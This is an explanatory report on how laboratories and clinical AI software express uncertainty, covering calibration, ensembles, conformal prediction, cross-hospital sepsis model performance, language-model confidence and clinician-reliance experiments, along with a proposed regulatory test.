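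The interviewers also described a patient whose cholesterol rose from 140 to 190 mg/dL, both within the normal range. This 36% increase is more than twice the threshold in the table. Nearly 80% of the clinicians accepted that the difference could matter, usually because of drugs or diet, while about 20% did not consider it significant. Most reached a sensible conclusion without the formula, but a printed flag might have helped the rest.

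The interviews tested clinicians' knowledge but not whether printing uncertainty on reports would improve their decisions. Plebani and colleagues report that their hospital laboratory in Padua, Italy, added its total error to some reports and the reference change value to others. Some physicians were concerned at first, partly because "total error" sounded like an admission of mistakes. Most users later said they were satisfied, particularly with the reference change value. The paper gives no numbers and does not compare patients' treatment before and after the change, so it shows only that doctors can come to accept the extra information.

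### The argument over printing

Plebani and colleagues make the main case for printing uncertainty on laboratory reports. When a result is close to a limit, a doctor who sees the uncertainty can tell that the patient's true value could be on either side, which may prevent a wrong diagnosis. They prefer to print the range itself, such as "61 to 67", because a doctor who sees "±5%" has to calculate it. The report should also state the confidence level.

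The low number of requests for measurement uncertainty lends some support to printing it on reports. A doctor who has never heard of it won't ask for it, so disclosure on request mostly reaches people who already understand the problem.

Opponents reply that the figure measures the wrong thing. Fritsma Factor, a specialist blog, objects to adding "a column of distracting data" that ignores the main causes of laboratory error. It also points out that measurement uncertainty leaves out a test's sensitivity, specificity and predictive values. A troponin result can be precise without showing whether the patient is having a heart attack, because other conditions also raise troponin. A narrow printed range might make the doctor too confident in the diagnosis.

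Laboratories can add caveats to the uncertainty figures they report, but these may defeat the purpose of reporting them. Westgard's *How uncertainty is used in the real world* reproduces one laboratory's statement, which tells clinicians that the figure is for comparing laboratories and includes only analytical sources of uncertainty. A doctor could reasonably conclude that the figure has nothing to do with the patient.

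Plebani's position has changed. In a 2004 proposal, he recommended leaving laboratory uncertainty off reports for tests that have a decision limit, and making the laboratory responsible for reducing its error instead. In the later article, he recommends printing the uncertainty for some of those tests, including glucose. But he still advises against reporting measurement uncertainty for tests that doctors use mainly to monitor patients, and prefers the reference change value for those.

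The best case is for printing uncertainty information on laboratory reports selectively. As with risk intervals, an uncertainty range helps mainly when it crosses a decision limit. A flag helps when the change between two results exceeds the reference change value. Ozturk Emre and colleagues also suggest flagging significant changes, so that clinicians wouldn't need to learn the formula for that value. The evidence for selective printing is still thin, because it rests mostly on reasoning about what doctors need.

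### What supports the laboratory's figures

Doctors have some reason to believe a laboratory's margin of error, because laboratories can check their measurements against outside standards. Software makers have only partial substitutes for those standards.

**Reference materials** are samples with a known content. ISO gives the example of human serum solutions of the hormone cortisol, each with a certified value and a stated uncertainty. Laboratories set up their instruments with calibrators that manufacturers can trace to such materials through a chain of comparisons. This works only if the material behaves like a real patient's sample.

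The nearest equivalent to a laboratory's reference sample is a collection of patient records with known outcomes, because nobody can make a reference patient with a 30% risk of sepsis. Biopsy results can show whether each mark that cancer-detection software makes on a scan was right, but outcomes can only show whether a risk score is calibrated across a group. A collection also loses its value as a test if developers train their models on it.

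In **proficiency testing**, or external quality assessment, an outside organiser sends the same samples to many laboratories and compares their results. *Preanalytic and analytic factors affecting the measurement of haemoglobin concentration* describes an Australasian programme that sends two blood samples a month to each participating laboratory. Between 748 and 890 laboratories took part each year from 2010 to 2019. Because every laboratory gets the same stable material, differences in the results come mostly from the laboratories' instruments.

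These comparisons can explain puzzling results. Gulati and Becker imagine four vitamin D methods that give averages from 19 to 24 for the same material. A patient who changed laboratories could appear to improve from 20 to 24 without any change in vitamin D. Agreement between laboratories does not prove accuracy, though, because they may all share the same bias. Even where no scheme exists, *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories* calls it unacceptable for a laboratory to make no comparison with others.

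The US, EU, British and Canadian device rules do not require hospitals to run a shared set of cases through their decision support software. Such a scheme is feasible for many products, and it could catch faulty installations, such as a sepsis tool that reads a laboratory value in the wrong units. It would be less good at detecting differences between hospitals' patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues found such differences in their 2026 study, which tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model at four health systems.

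**Allowable-error limits** define how much uncertainty is acceptable. ISO recommends basing them on medical needs and notes that most laboratory measurements have no legal limit. Without a legal limit, whether a test passes can depend on which limit is chosen. In Gulati and Becker's potassium example, the relative uncertainty is 6.6%, which meets the laboratory's goal of less than 10%. The same method would fail Aljohani's target of 2.0%, which is derived from natural variation.

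Decision support software has no generally accepted limit on how wide its risk intervals can be or how poorly calibrated it can be. If a regulator required disclosure without setting such limits, a manufacturer could comply by truthfully reporting that a patient's risk was between 5% and 75%.

### What carries over to software

Clinical software could most easily copy the comparator from laboratory reports. A predicted sepsis risk of 15% is easier to interpret beside the average for similar inpatients, say 5%, the threshold at which the hospital wants staff to act, and the patient's previous score. A manufacturer could also produce something like a reference change value by measuring how much the score fluctuates in patients whose condition is stable. A nurse could then see whether a rise from 15% to 20% was unusual.

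Error data available on request would suit a hospital committee choosing a product or a researcher testing one. The laboratory surveys suggest that few clinicians would ask for them, so a warning clinicians need during a decision has to appear automatically. Laboratories also have specialists who can explain a figure over the phone. A software rule based on ISO 15189 would have to specify who answers such questions and whether they must discuss the errors that the figure does not include.

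A US laboratory that adopts a manufacturer's reference interval must verify that the interval suits its own patients. Hospitals could have a similar duty to check a risk score's calibration before relying on it. This would be harder than verifying a normal range because the hospital would need patients' outcomes as well as their scores. A small hospital might wait years for enough cases of sepsis.

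Two laboratories can both try to measure a defined quantity, such as the concentration of glucose in plasma, and the scatter in repeated measurements of one sample shows part of the error. Clinical decision support software has no equivalent measurement. A patient's risk of sepsis depends on the group the model puts the patient in, so two well-calibrated tools could give the same patient risks of 15% and 40% without either making a measurement error.

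Most risk models give the same answer when someone runs them twice on the same record, so the repeatability studies that FDA recommends reveal little about the models' error. To find out how uncertain a predicted risk is, developers have to vary the model, for example by retraining it on different samples of patients, or compare its past predictions with patients' actual outcomes.

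## How software estimates its uncertainty, and how to test the estimate

Developers can make software estimate its uncertainty in several ways. Anyone with enough patient records can test most of these estimates against what happened to the patients. Estimates that pass this test where the software was developed often fail it at another hospital. An interval around one patient's risk is the hardest estimate to test, because the patient's outcome doesn't show what the risk was.

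### Calibrated probabilities

The simplest estimate of uncertainty is the probability that the model already computes. A neural network that reads X-rays, for example, gives each possible diagnosis a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. This conversion doesn't guarantee that the probabilities match real frequencies, so developers often add a correction. They run the finished model on new patients, compare its predictions with the outcomes, and fit a simple formula that moves the probabilities towards the observed frequencies. *Decoding Radiomics*, a guide to machine learning in medical imaging, gives two examples. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits a series of rising steps.

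To test calibration, a researcher sorts patients into bands of predicted risk and counts the outcomes in each band. The table shows this test for the invented sepsis tool, which scored 1,000 patients, 50 of whom had sepsis. In this example, the tool raises an alert at a risk of 10%.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Average prediction | Patients with sepsis | Observed frequency (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
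| Under 10% | 865 | 1% | 10 | 1.2% (0.6% to 2.1%) |
| 10% to 30% | 75 | 20% | 10 | 13% (7% to 23%) |
| 30% to 60% | 40 | 45% | 18 | 45% (31% to 60%) |
| Over 60% | 20 | 80% | 12 | 60% (39% to 78%) |

The tool's estimates are close to right for most patients, but it overestimates the highest risks. Of the 20 patients it gave a risk of about 80%, about 60% had sepsis. The interval around that 60% just excludes 80%, so the gap is probably not due to chance, although the sample is small.

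Researchers often reduce such a table to one number, the expected calibration error. This is the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies, weighted by the number of patients in each band. Here it is only about one percentage point, or 0.01, despite the 20-point error among the sickest patients, because 865 of the 1,000 patients are in the lowest band. A regulator that limited only the expected calibration error would therefore approve this tool.

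Real models can have the same weakness. *An interpretable machine learning model using routine clinical indicators* describes a model of sepsis risk in children. In patients outside the development data, its predictions matched the observed frequencies over part of the range, but not at high predicted risks.

### Disagreement among models

An ensemble is a set of models that a developer trains separately for the same task. The software runs all of them on each patient and reports their average prediction and how much the predictions differ. Suppose five models give one patient sepsis risks of 12%, 13%, 14%, 15% and 16%, and give another patient 5%, 8%, 12%, 15% and 30%. The average is 14% for both patients, but the second estimate deserves much less trust because the models disagree more.

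Developers can create the models by bootstrapping, which Riley and colleagues recommend for risk intervals. The developer draws a new sample at random from the original patients, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and then rebuilds the model from scratch. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the risks the models predict for a patient form that patient's uncertainty interval. Bootstrapping works with any type of model, but it can take a lot of computing for deep learning. The software also has to include all 1,000 models, or an equivalent statistical summary, to produce an interval for a new patient. Most existing models come with neither, so a hospital can't add the intervals later.

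Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation to train than an ensemble. The developer trains one neural network, and the software runs it several times on the same patient, switching off a random selection of its internal units each time. The variation between runs is the measure of uncertainty. Fan points out that this avoids training several models but still slows the software down, because each patient needs several runs. According to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, Monte Carlo dropout's estimates may also be less well calibrated than an ensemble's.

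Two models with the same accuracy can give the same patient different risk estimates, because the usual measure of accuracy is an average over the whole group. This measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Suppose one sepsis model relies mainly on lactate and another mainly on blood pressure. Most patients with sepsis have abnormal values for both, so the models could have the same AUC. But a patient with high lactate and normal blood pressure might get a risk of 35% from the first model and 10% from the second.

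*Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) notes that such differences can be large enough to change a patient's treatment. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* describes individual-level instability as often severe. Even averages can be unstable when there is little training data. In one of that paper's simulations, 1,000 models, each built from 100 patients, gave the same subgroup an average risk that mostly ranged from 10% to 30%.

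Some groups of patients get less reliable estimates than others. Riley and colleagues cite a model that predicts whether cancer patients will need acute care after starting chemotherapy. Its estimates were more uncertain for Black patients than for other groups.

An ensemble reflects only the sources of variation that the developer built into it, which may be a small part of the total, as the ovarian tumour study by Barreñada and colleagues showed. Models trained on one hospital's records also share the gaps in those records, so their predictions for an unusual patient may be very similar and all wrong.

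### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a prediction set, a list of possible answers that contains the right one at a rate the developer chooses. For a 90% rate and 99 calibration patients, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on 99 patients whose diagnoses are known and whom the developer did not use for training.
2. Give each patient an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct diagnosis.
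3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose it is 0.78.
4. For each new patient, list every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.22, which is 1 − 0.78.

If the model gives a new patient probabilities of 0.55 for pneumonia, 0.30 for heart failure and 0.15 for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), the list contains pneumonia and heart failure.

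The method works because the new patient can be treated as the hundredth member of the group. If all 100 patients come from the same population, the new patient's error score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the correct diagnosis is on the list. This reasoning holds even if the model is inaccurate or its probabilities are poorly calibrated, although a poor model produces longer lists.

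The 90% is also an average over many possible calibration groups. With only 99 patients, a hospital's long-run rate will usually be between 83% and 95%, depending on which patients the developer used. A larger calibration group narrows this range.

In the example, the list leaves out pulmonary embolism, which had a 15% probability and can kill quickly. The standard method treats every missed diagnosis as equally bad, so a doctor should not assume that diagnoses left off the list are safe to ignore.

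A correct average can also hide a serious failure in one group of patients. If the lists contain the right diagnosis for 93% of patients in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the population, and for 63% of patients in the remaining tenth, the overall rate is 0.9 × 93% + 0.1 × 63% = 90%. The manufacturer's claim is true, but 37% of patients in the smaller group get a list without the right diagnosis.

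Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, found this pattern in a test on photographs of seven skin conditions. The lists of possible diagnoses included the right answer often enough to meet the overall target, but they exceeded it for ordinary moles and fell short for every other condition, including melanoma, which can be deadly. Because moles were common in the data and melanoma was rarer, the high rate for harmless moles offset the low rate for melanoma.

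Developers can calibrate each group separately, but this takes many patients. A group with four calibration patients cannot support a 90% rate by this method, because even the largest of their error scores would cover the next patient only 80% of the time. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) measured the effect in software that predicts the course of Alzheimer's disease. For patients who already had the disease, prediction ranges from a shared calibration covered 89% of outcomes, while ranges from a separate calibration, intended to be fairer to them, covered only 71%. According to *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026), several other methods improve the rate for particular groups, but often by making the lists much longer.

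Even without subgroups, lists can be too long to be useful. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) applied the procedure above to two small language models that answered multiple-choice medical questions. The lists contained the right answer almost exactly as often as intended. But at the 90% setting, they included on average between 63% and 89% of the options, depending on the model and the language. In the worst case, two-thirds of the lists included every option.

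Conformal prediction is least useful for yes-or-no questions. The sepsis tool could show only "sepsis", "no sepsis" or both. As Mehrtens and colleagues point out, software could include the right answer in 90% of its lists by answering "both" for nine patients in ten and giving only the wrong answer for the tenth. A regulator that asks how often the lists contain the right answer should also ask how long they are.

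### Detecting unfamiliar patients

All the methods so far can mislead when a patient is unlike those in the development data, so some software checks separately for such patients. One approach trains a second model to compress typical inputs and rebuild them. A model trained on thousands of adult chest X-rays will rebuild another adult chest X-ray well but make large errors on a child's X-ray or an image from an unusual scanner. When the error exceeds a threshold, the software shows a warning or withholds its output. Paragon Health Institute's *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* proposes a check with a similar purpose, called Digital Similarity Analysis.

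The developer has to choose the threshold, and a strict one triggers warnings for many patients the software would have handled well. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* cautions that one threshold may not suit every setting. A scanner that is unusual at one hospital may be the only one at another, where the warning would appear for every patient.

A warning that an input is unusual does not show that the output is wrong. The lack of a warning does not prove that the output is safe to rely on either, because the software can give the wrong probability for an ordinary image if the hospital's patients differ as a group from those in its training data.

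### Why calibration fails at a new hospital

A predicted probability depends partly on how common the condition was where the developer built the model. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* illustrates this with hypothetical breast images that a radiologist would class as either "probably benign" or "suspicious". In the development data, 90% of the images were "probably benign". The model gives one image a 70% probability of being "probably benign" and a 30% probability of being "suspicious".

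Suppose a clinic uses the same model, but only 60% of its images are "probably benign". The odds of "probably benign" were 9 to 1 in the development data and are 1.5 to 1 at the clinic, so they are six times lower. The odds for this image therefore fall from 70:30, or about 2.3, to about 0.39, which is a probability of 28%. The correct answer is now "suspicious", with a probability of 72%. The software has not malfunctioned, and a detector of unfamiliar images would not flag the image, because only the mix of cases has changed.

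If prevalence is the only difference, the hospital can correct for it with this calculation. Other differences are harder to correct. A hospital may order blood tests at different times, use another scanner, or treat patients earlier, and each can change what a given set of measurements implies about a patient's risk.

Mehrtens and colleagues tested both kinds of change on a model that classified microscope images of tissue as containing a tumour or not. The lists met their target on images from the three clinics that supplied the training data. They missed it on images from two other clinics and when the researchers changed the proportions of the two classes. Recalibration with 1,000 images from the new clinics restored the target rate. Local testing can therefore find and fix the problem, but a hospital needs confirmed diagnoses for the images it uses.

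A score from deployed sepsis software can mean different things at different hospitals, so it can't be carried over from one to another. Wong and colleagues found that the second version of Epic's model detected 60% of sepsis cases at a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth and 37 at Emory Healthcare, even after each site had adjusted the model to its own past patients. With those thresholds, a patient with a score of 30 would trigger an alert at the first two sites but not at the others. The thresholds don't measure calibration directly, because sites also differ in how hard their cases are to detect. The first version of the model, which more than 100 organisations were still using in August 2025, had poor calibration in several independent tests.

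*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of models for intensive care patients with sepsis, found that fewer than half of the studies reported a test on outside data. Many used the same two public databases, so studies that appear separate may include some of the same patients. Good calibration in such a study is weak evidence that the model will be well calibrated at a hospital that contributed no data.

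### Language models

Developers can get a confidence estimate from a language-model assistant in three ways. The assistant can state a figure in its answer, such as "90% confident". The developer can read the probabilities the model computes for each possible next word, or for the letters A to D in a multiple-choice question. Or the software can ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree.

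Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues tested models' stated confidence with 500 questions from Indian medical entrance examinations (*When Confidence Fails*, 2026). They then replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and recorded how often each model chose it. The table gives both results.

| Model | Correct answers | Average stated confidence | Expected calibration error | Chose "insufficient information" |
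|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 0.040 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 0.119 | 38% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 91% | 0.171 | 16% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 90% | 0.193 | 37% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 99% | 0.489 | 24% |

Stated confidence was close to accuracy for GPT-5 but nearly meaningless for Mistral, which was wrong half the time and almost always stated near-certainty. Newer models now outperform all five models, so the figures do not describe the best assistants currently on sale. The figures still show that calibration differs greatly between models, so a manufacturer has to measure it for the model it uses.

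GPT-5 was the best calibrated on the ordinary questions but among the worst at choosing "insufficient information", so a good result on one test does not predict a good result on the other. The second test may be somewhat unfair. Its questions still contained all their original information and lacked only the right option, so a model could reasonably treat "insufficient information" as false. GPT-5 also lowered its average confidence to 69%, and it gave a wrong answer with more than 80% confidence in only 19% of cases, compared with 43% for GPT-4o.

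When the researchers warned in the question that the information might be insufficient and asked for caution, GPT-4o's average confidence fell only from 91% to 90%. A manufacturer that relies on such an instruction to make its assistant cautious would need to show that the instruction works.

Stated confidence can also conflict with the model's internal probabilities. In the test without a correct option, Llama's average stated confidence was 97%, while the average probability it assigned to its chosen letter was 28%. The researchers could not compare the two for GPT-5 because OpenAI's interface did not provide the probabilities. A company that builds an assistant on another company's model may have the same problem, and would then have to rely on stated confidence or repeated answers.

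Internal probabilities need correction too. Mariya found that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave more than 99% probability to its answer on 69% of the English questions, but only 66% of those answers were right. Before correction, the expected calibration error ranged from 0.242 to 0.486 across the two models and two languages. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a single number to make its probabilities less extreme, removed 82% to 93% of this error.

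Correction improved the calibration of the other model, Jais, but the corrected confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. It was near 30% on almost every Arabic question, about the same as the model's accuracy, so the calibration error was small. Confidence was more useful for Qwen in English, where answering only the most confident fifth of the questions cut the error rate from 44% to 10%. A regulator should therefore ask for the error rate among the answers that the software presents as confident, as well as for calibration.

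Software can estimate its uncertainty by asking a model the same question several times and measuring how often the answers agree. This requires no access to the model's internals, but agreement is hard to count when the answers are free text. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, notes that several expressions can have the same meaning. If an assistant answers "pneumonia" eight times, "chest infection" once and "heart failure" once, the software has to determine whether "pneumonia" and "chest infection" count as the same answer. Repetition also multiplies the computation needed for each answer, and it can't reveal a consistent mistake. A model that has learned a wrong drug dose may give that dose all ten times.

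### FDA's research programme

FDA scientists are working on several of these problems. *Evaluation Methods for Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* describes an FDA research project that aims to help developers and reviewers choose suitable measures of performance. The project also aims to develop ways to quantify uncertainty, show it to users where applicable, and measure how it affects them. FDA expects this work to let its reviewers assess the calibration of a device's uncertainty estimates. The page sets no requirements for manufacturers.

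Like Health Canada, the FDA is concerned about reference diagnoses on which experts disagree. For sepsis, the choice of which cases to count can greatly change how accurate a tool's risk estimates appear. In *An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection*, a specialist reviewed 119 hospital stays from one ward and classed 11 as confirmed sepsis, 47 as possible sepsis and 61 as no sepsis. The share of stays with sepsis is 9% if only the confirmed cases count and 49% if the possible ones count too, so an average risk estimate of 30% for this ward would be far too high by the first definition and far too low by the second.

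FDA is also studying how to monitor AI devices after they go on sale. Its *Artificial Intelligence Program* lists the lack of methods for doing this among the gaps it intends to fill. FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes work on tools that detect changes in a device's inputs, monitor its outputs and identify why its performance has changed.

### Does the lack of a standard method rule out a requirement?

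The field largely lacks a standard method for estimating uncertainty, so manufacturers can object that regulators have nothing to require. Fan suggests different techniques for health records, images and continuous monitoring data, and each has drawbacks. The *1st workshop on Medical Video AI Assessment and Uncertainty Quantification* acknowledges that innovation has in some instances outpaced the development of evaluation methods.

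A regulator can test most uncertainty estimates without prescribing how software produces them. It can use patients' outcomes to check whether predicted risks are calibrated, and whether a list of diagnoses meant to contain the right one 90% of the time does so. Only the test needs to be standard, and its main components already exist. *Decoding Radiomics* describes a quality checklist for imaging studies with separate items for uncertainty and calibration. *Artificial intelligence across oncologic theranostics*, a 2026 review of AI in targeted radiation treatment, recommends reporting calibration, how often intervals contain the true value, performance on unfamiliar data, and how often the software defers to a person. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2025) calls on regulators to adopt benchmarks for calibration, unfamiliar inputs and deferral.

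The objection is stronger against intervals around an individual patient's risk. A researcher can check them only by rebuilding the model many times, and the resulting spread depends on what varies between the rebuilt models. Regulators would have to agree on what should vary before they could compare one manufacturer's intervals with another's.

### A test that a regulator could require

The manufacturer would test the software on patients from hospitals that contributed no data to its development, including training and calibration. Before the test, it would define the condition and what counts as one prediction, such as each score or each hospital stay. What counts as one prediction affects both the AUC and the positive predictive value. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC of Epic's model was 0.86 per hospital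 stay and 0.62 per score.

Ideally, staff should not see the scores during the test. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and Wong and colleagues used those orders to identify suspected infection. They acknowledge that alerts could therefore have made the model look more accurate than it was, although the rate of sepsis at their sites did not rise after the new version arrived. Early treatment can instead make a good model for predicting death appear to overestimate the risk, because fewer patients die than predicted if the treatment works.

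The test also needs many patients. To measure a frequency of about 45% to within five percentage points, a study needs roughly 380 patients in that band. The invented tool puts only 40 of every 1,000 patients there, so the study would need about 9,500 inpatients. One large hospital or several smaller ones could provide that many.

The manufacturer would name the subgroups before seeing the results. Age, sex, ethnicity, hospital and type of scanner are obvious candidates. Others depend on the condition. For sepsis, patients could be grouped by whether they developed it before or after admission, since Wong and colleagues consider cases that begin in hospital harder to predict. If a subgroup is too small to test, the manufacturer should disclose that in the labelling instead of implying that the overall result applies.

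A common approach is to accept a prediction unless the data show it to be wrong. A tool can pass this test more easily in a small study because the interval is wider. In the sepsis table, patients with an average prediction of 20% had an observed frequency of 13%, with an interval of 7% to 23%. The tool would pass because the interval includes 20%. A stricter rule would set a tolerance, such as requiring the whole interval to lie within five points of the prediction, in this case from 15% to 25%. The tool would fail this rule because the true frequency could be as low as 7%. The manufacturer could then run a larger study or recalibrate the tool.

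A tolerance of five percentage points would be too loose for low risks, since a tool could show 1% for patients whose real risk was 5%. The tolerance should be tightest around the threshold at which clinicians act. No regulator or standards body has settled these numbers, so the ones in this table are only examples.

| What the software shows | What to measure | Example of a tolerance |
|---|---|---|
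| A risk | Observed frequency in each band of predicted risk | Whole interval within five points of the prediction, and closer for low risks |
| An interval around a risk | Spread when the developer rebuilds the model with other samples, methods and hospitals | None until regulators agree on what must vary |
| A list of diagnoses | How often it contains the right one, and its average length | 90% overall and at least 85% in each named subgroup |
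| A warning about unfamiliar input | Share of deliberately unfamiliar cases with a warning, and of ordinary cases | At least 90% of the first and at most 5% of the second |
| No output, because the case is too uncertain | How often this happens, and the error rate for the other patients | Limits on both, fixed before the test |
| A language model's confidence | Accuracy at each level of confidence, and responses when no option is right | Same as for a risk, plus a minimum rate of declining to answer |

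One test before sale is not enough, because performance varies so much between hospitals. Each hospital would check the software before staff start to rely on it. The manufacturer would repeat the full test after changing the model, and *Accuracy Is Not Risk* recommends repeating it after a change in the patient population or the interface too. A yearly check could catch slower changes, such as new treatment habits. More frequent testing is possible, at least for a hospital that runs its own software. One example is the sepsis system whose specialist reviewed 119 stays. Its developers retrain and validate it every month with newly labelled cases, and replace the model in use only if the new one performs better.

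A small hospital could not assemble 9,500 inpatients for each check, but large errors show up in small samples. Suppose the software's lists should contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time, but do so for only 63 of 100 local patients. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 53% to 72%, which is enough reason to stop using the lists until someone has recalibrated them.

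## Experiments on how clinicians respond to displayed confidence

So far, little experimental evidence shows that clinicians make better decisions when software displays its confidence. A low confidence figure tends to make them more cautious, but that helps only if the figure is low when the software is wrong. In an experiment with 259 clinicians, withholding doubtful advice prevented the unneeded treatments that wrong advice had caused, but the clinicians missed more needed treatments than they did without any software.

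### What an experiment has to show

A good display improves appropriate reliance, which means that clinicians follow more of the software's correct advice and less of its wrong advice. Raising or lowering their trust in the software is not enough to achieve this.

Suppose a doctor answers 100 yes-or-no questions with the help of software that gets 80 of them right. Without a confidence display, the doctor follows 60 of the 80 correct suggestions and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, and so gets 70 answers right (60 by following correct advice and 10 by rejecting wrong advice). A display makes the doctor warier, so they follow 55 correct suggestions and 5 wrong ones. They follow half as much wrong advice but still get 70 answers right (55 plus 15), because they also reject five more correct suggestions. Researchers who measured only over-reliance would judge this display a success. It might be one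 if following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting correct advice, but the researchers would have to show that.

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 skin lesions from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). After each rating, the dermatologists saw the AI's figure, such as 83%, and could change their own. The researchers had the AI give wrong figures for five lesions.

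The study uses two measures of appropriate reliance. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person who was wrong at first adopted the AI's correct advice. The dermatologists did so in 139 of 1,384 cases, or 10%. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which a person who was right at first kept their answer against wrong advice. They did so in 487 of 569 cases, or 86%. The second result is less impressive beside the first, because the dermatologists resisted nearly all advice, good or bad. After seeing the AI's figure, they changed 142 of 5,352 answers from wrong to right and 88 from right to wrong, so their accuracy rose by only one percentage point.

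Every dermatologist saw the AI's percentage, so the experiment does not show what the percentage added to the advice.

Clinicians' confidence in their own decisions is a poor substitute for these measures. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 clinicians became significantly more confident with AI support, but their diagnostic accuracy did not significantly improve. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues found that explanations increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the AI. This suggests that dermatologists will accept such software, but it does not show that they can tell when the software is wrong.

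### Withholding doubtful advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested abstention on clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians were asked to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have more than one. The AI scored each patient from 0 to 100 for each cause.

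Each clinician treated nine hypothetical patients based on real cases. They had no software for the first three. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to use a version that hid potentially harmful scores. This version replaced each hidden score with the message "the model defers to you". Three of the six patients had at least one score that this version would hide, nearly always because it was wrong. The table gives the results for those scores.

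| | No software | Score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when the patient did not need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment missed when the patient needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong advice led clinicians to give more unneeded treatments and miss more needed ones. Withholding that advice brought unneeded treatments back to the usual level but did not reduce missed treatments. Clinicians missed about 11 more of every 100 needed treatments when advice was withheld than when they worked without the software. Jabbour and colleagues warn that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in respiratory failure.

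The fall from 62% to 50% is very unlikely to be due to chance, so this experiment is strong evidence that wrong advice does harm. The five-point gain from withholding that advice is less certain, because the main analysis compares each group with the clinicians' unaided decisions, not with the other group.

The clinicians may have missed these treatments because they read a deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, or because the scores on the screen drew their attention away from the missing one. If the software gives a high score for heart failure and defers on pneumonia, a doctor may treat only the heart failure. Before they started, the clinicians had to tick a box confirming that a deferral was not an opinion about the patient. Telling users that the software has abstained may therefore not be enough to prevent this error, although fuller training might help.

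The experiment also makes abstention look better than it would be in practice. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, and they hid every wrong score. Only about one hidden score in nine was correct. Real software has to estimate which of its scores are wrong, so it would show some wrong scores and probably hide more correct ones.

### Showing a probability

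The experiment that comes closest to isolating a confidence figure is small. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, asked 28 US clinicians, 17 of them radiologists, to classify breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians read ten images at each of five stages:

1. No AI.
2. The AI's diagnosis.
3. The diagnosis, with a probability for each of the three answers.
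4. The same, with the suspected tumour marked on the image.
5. The same, with high-confidence and low-confidence areas of the tumour marked separately.

The AI had been right about 81% of images in testing. Clinicians were more accurate with the AI than without it, but adding the probabilities changed their accuracy by only half a percentage point. The probabilities had no significant effect on trust or on how much clinicians agreed with the AI, though clinicians rated it as less accurate after seeing them. Clinicians' accuracy was about seven percentage points lower in the last two stages than with the diagnosis alone. They also took longer at the final stage and found the AI harder to understand.

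With 28 people, the paper's figures imply a margin of error of about five points either way around the half-point change, so showing probabilities could still have a modest benefit or harm. Everyone also completed the stages in the same order, so practice or fatigue could have affected the later ones.

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) appears to analyse the same experiment, splitting the results by how confident the AI was. When the AI's highest probability was below 90%, clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer than when they saw no probability. At 90% or more, trust and agreement did not change significantly.

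The abstract of the 2025 paper makes a stronger claim, that high confidence scores substantially increased trust and led to over-reliance, which reduced accuracy. The detailed results do not support this. The increase in trust could easily be due to chance. The paper reports that accuracy fell by 1.5 points with high scores, which it lists as statistically significant, and by 8.7 points with low scores, which it lists as not significant. Both could be true only if the first estimate were about 30 times as precise as the second, so the two significance values are probably swapped. If they are, accuracy fell on the images with low scores. Those images may have been harder to read, and because high and low scores appeared on different images, the experiment cannot separate the effect of a score from the difficulty of the image.

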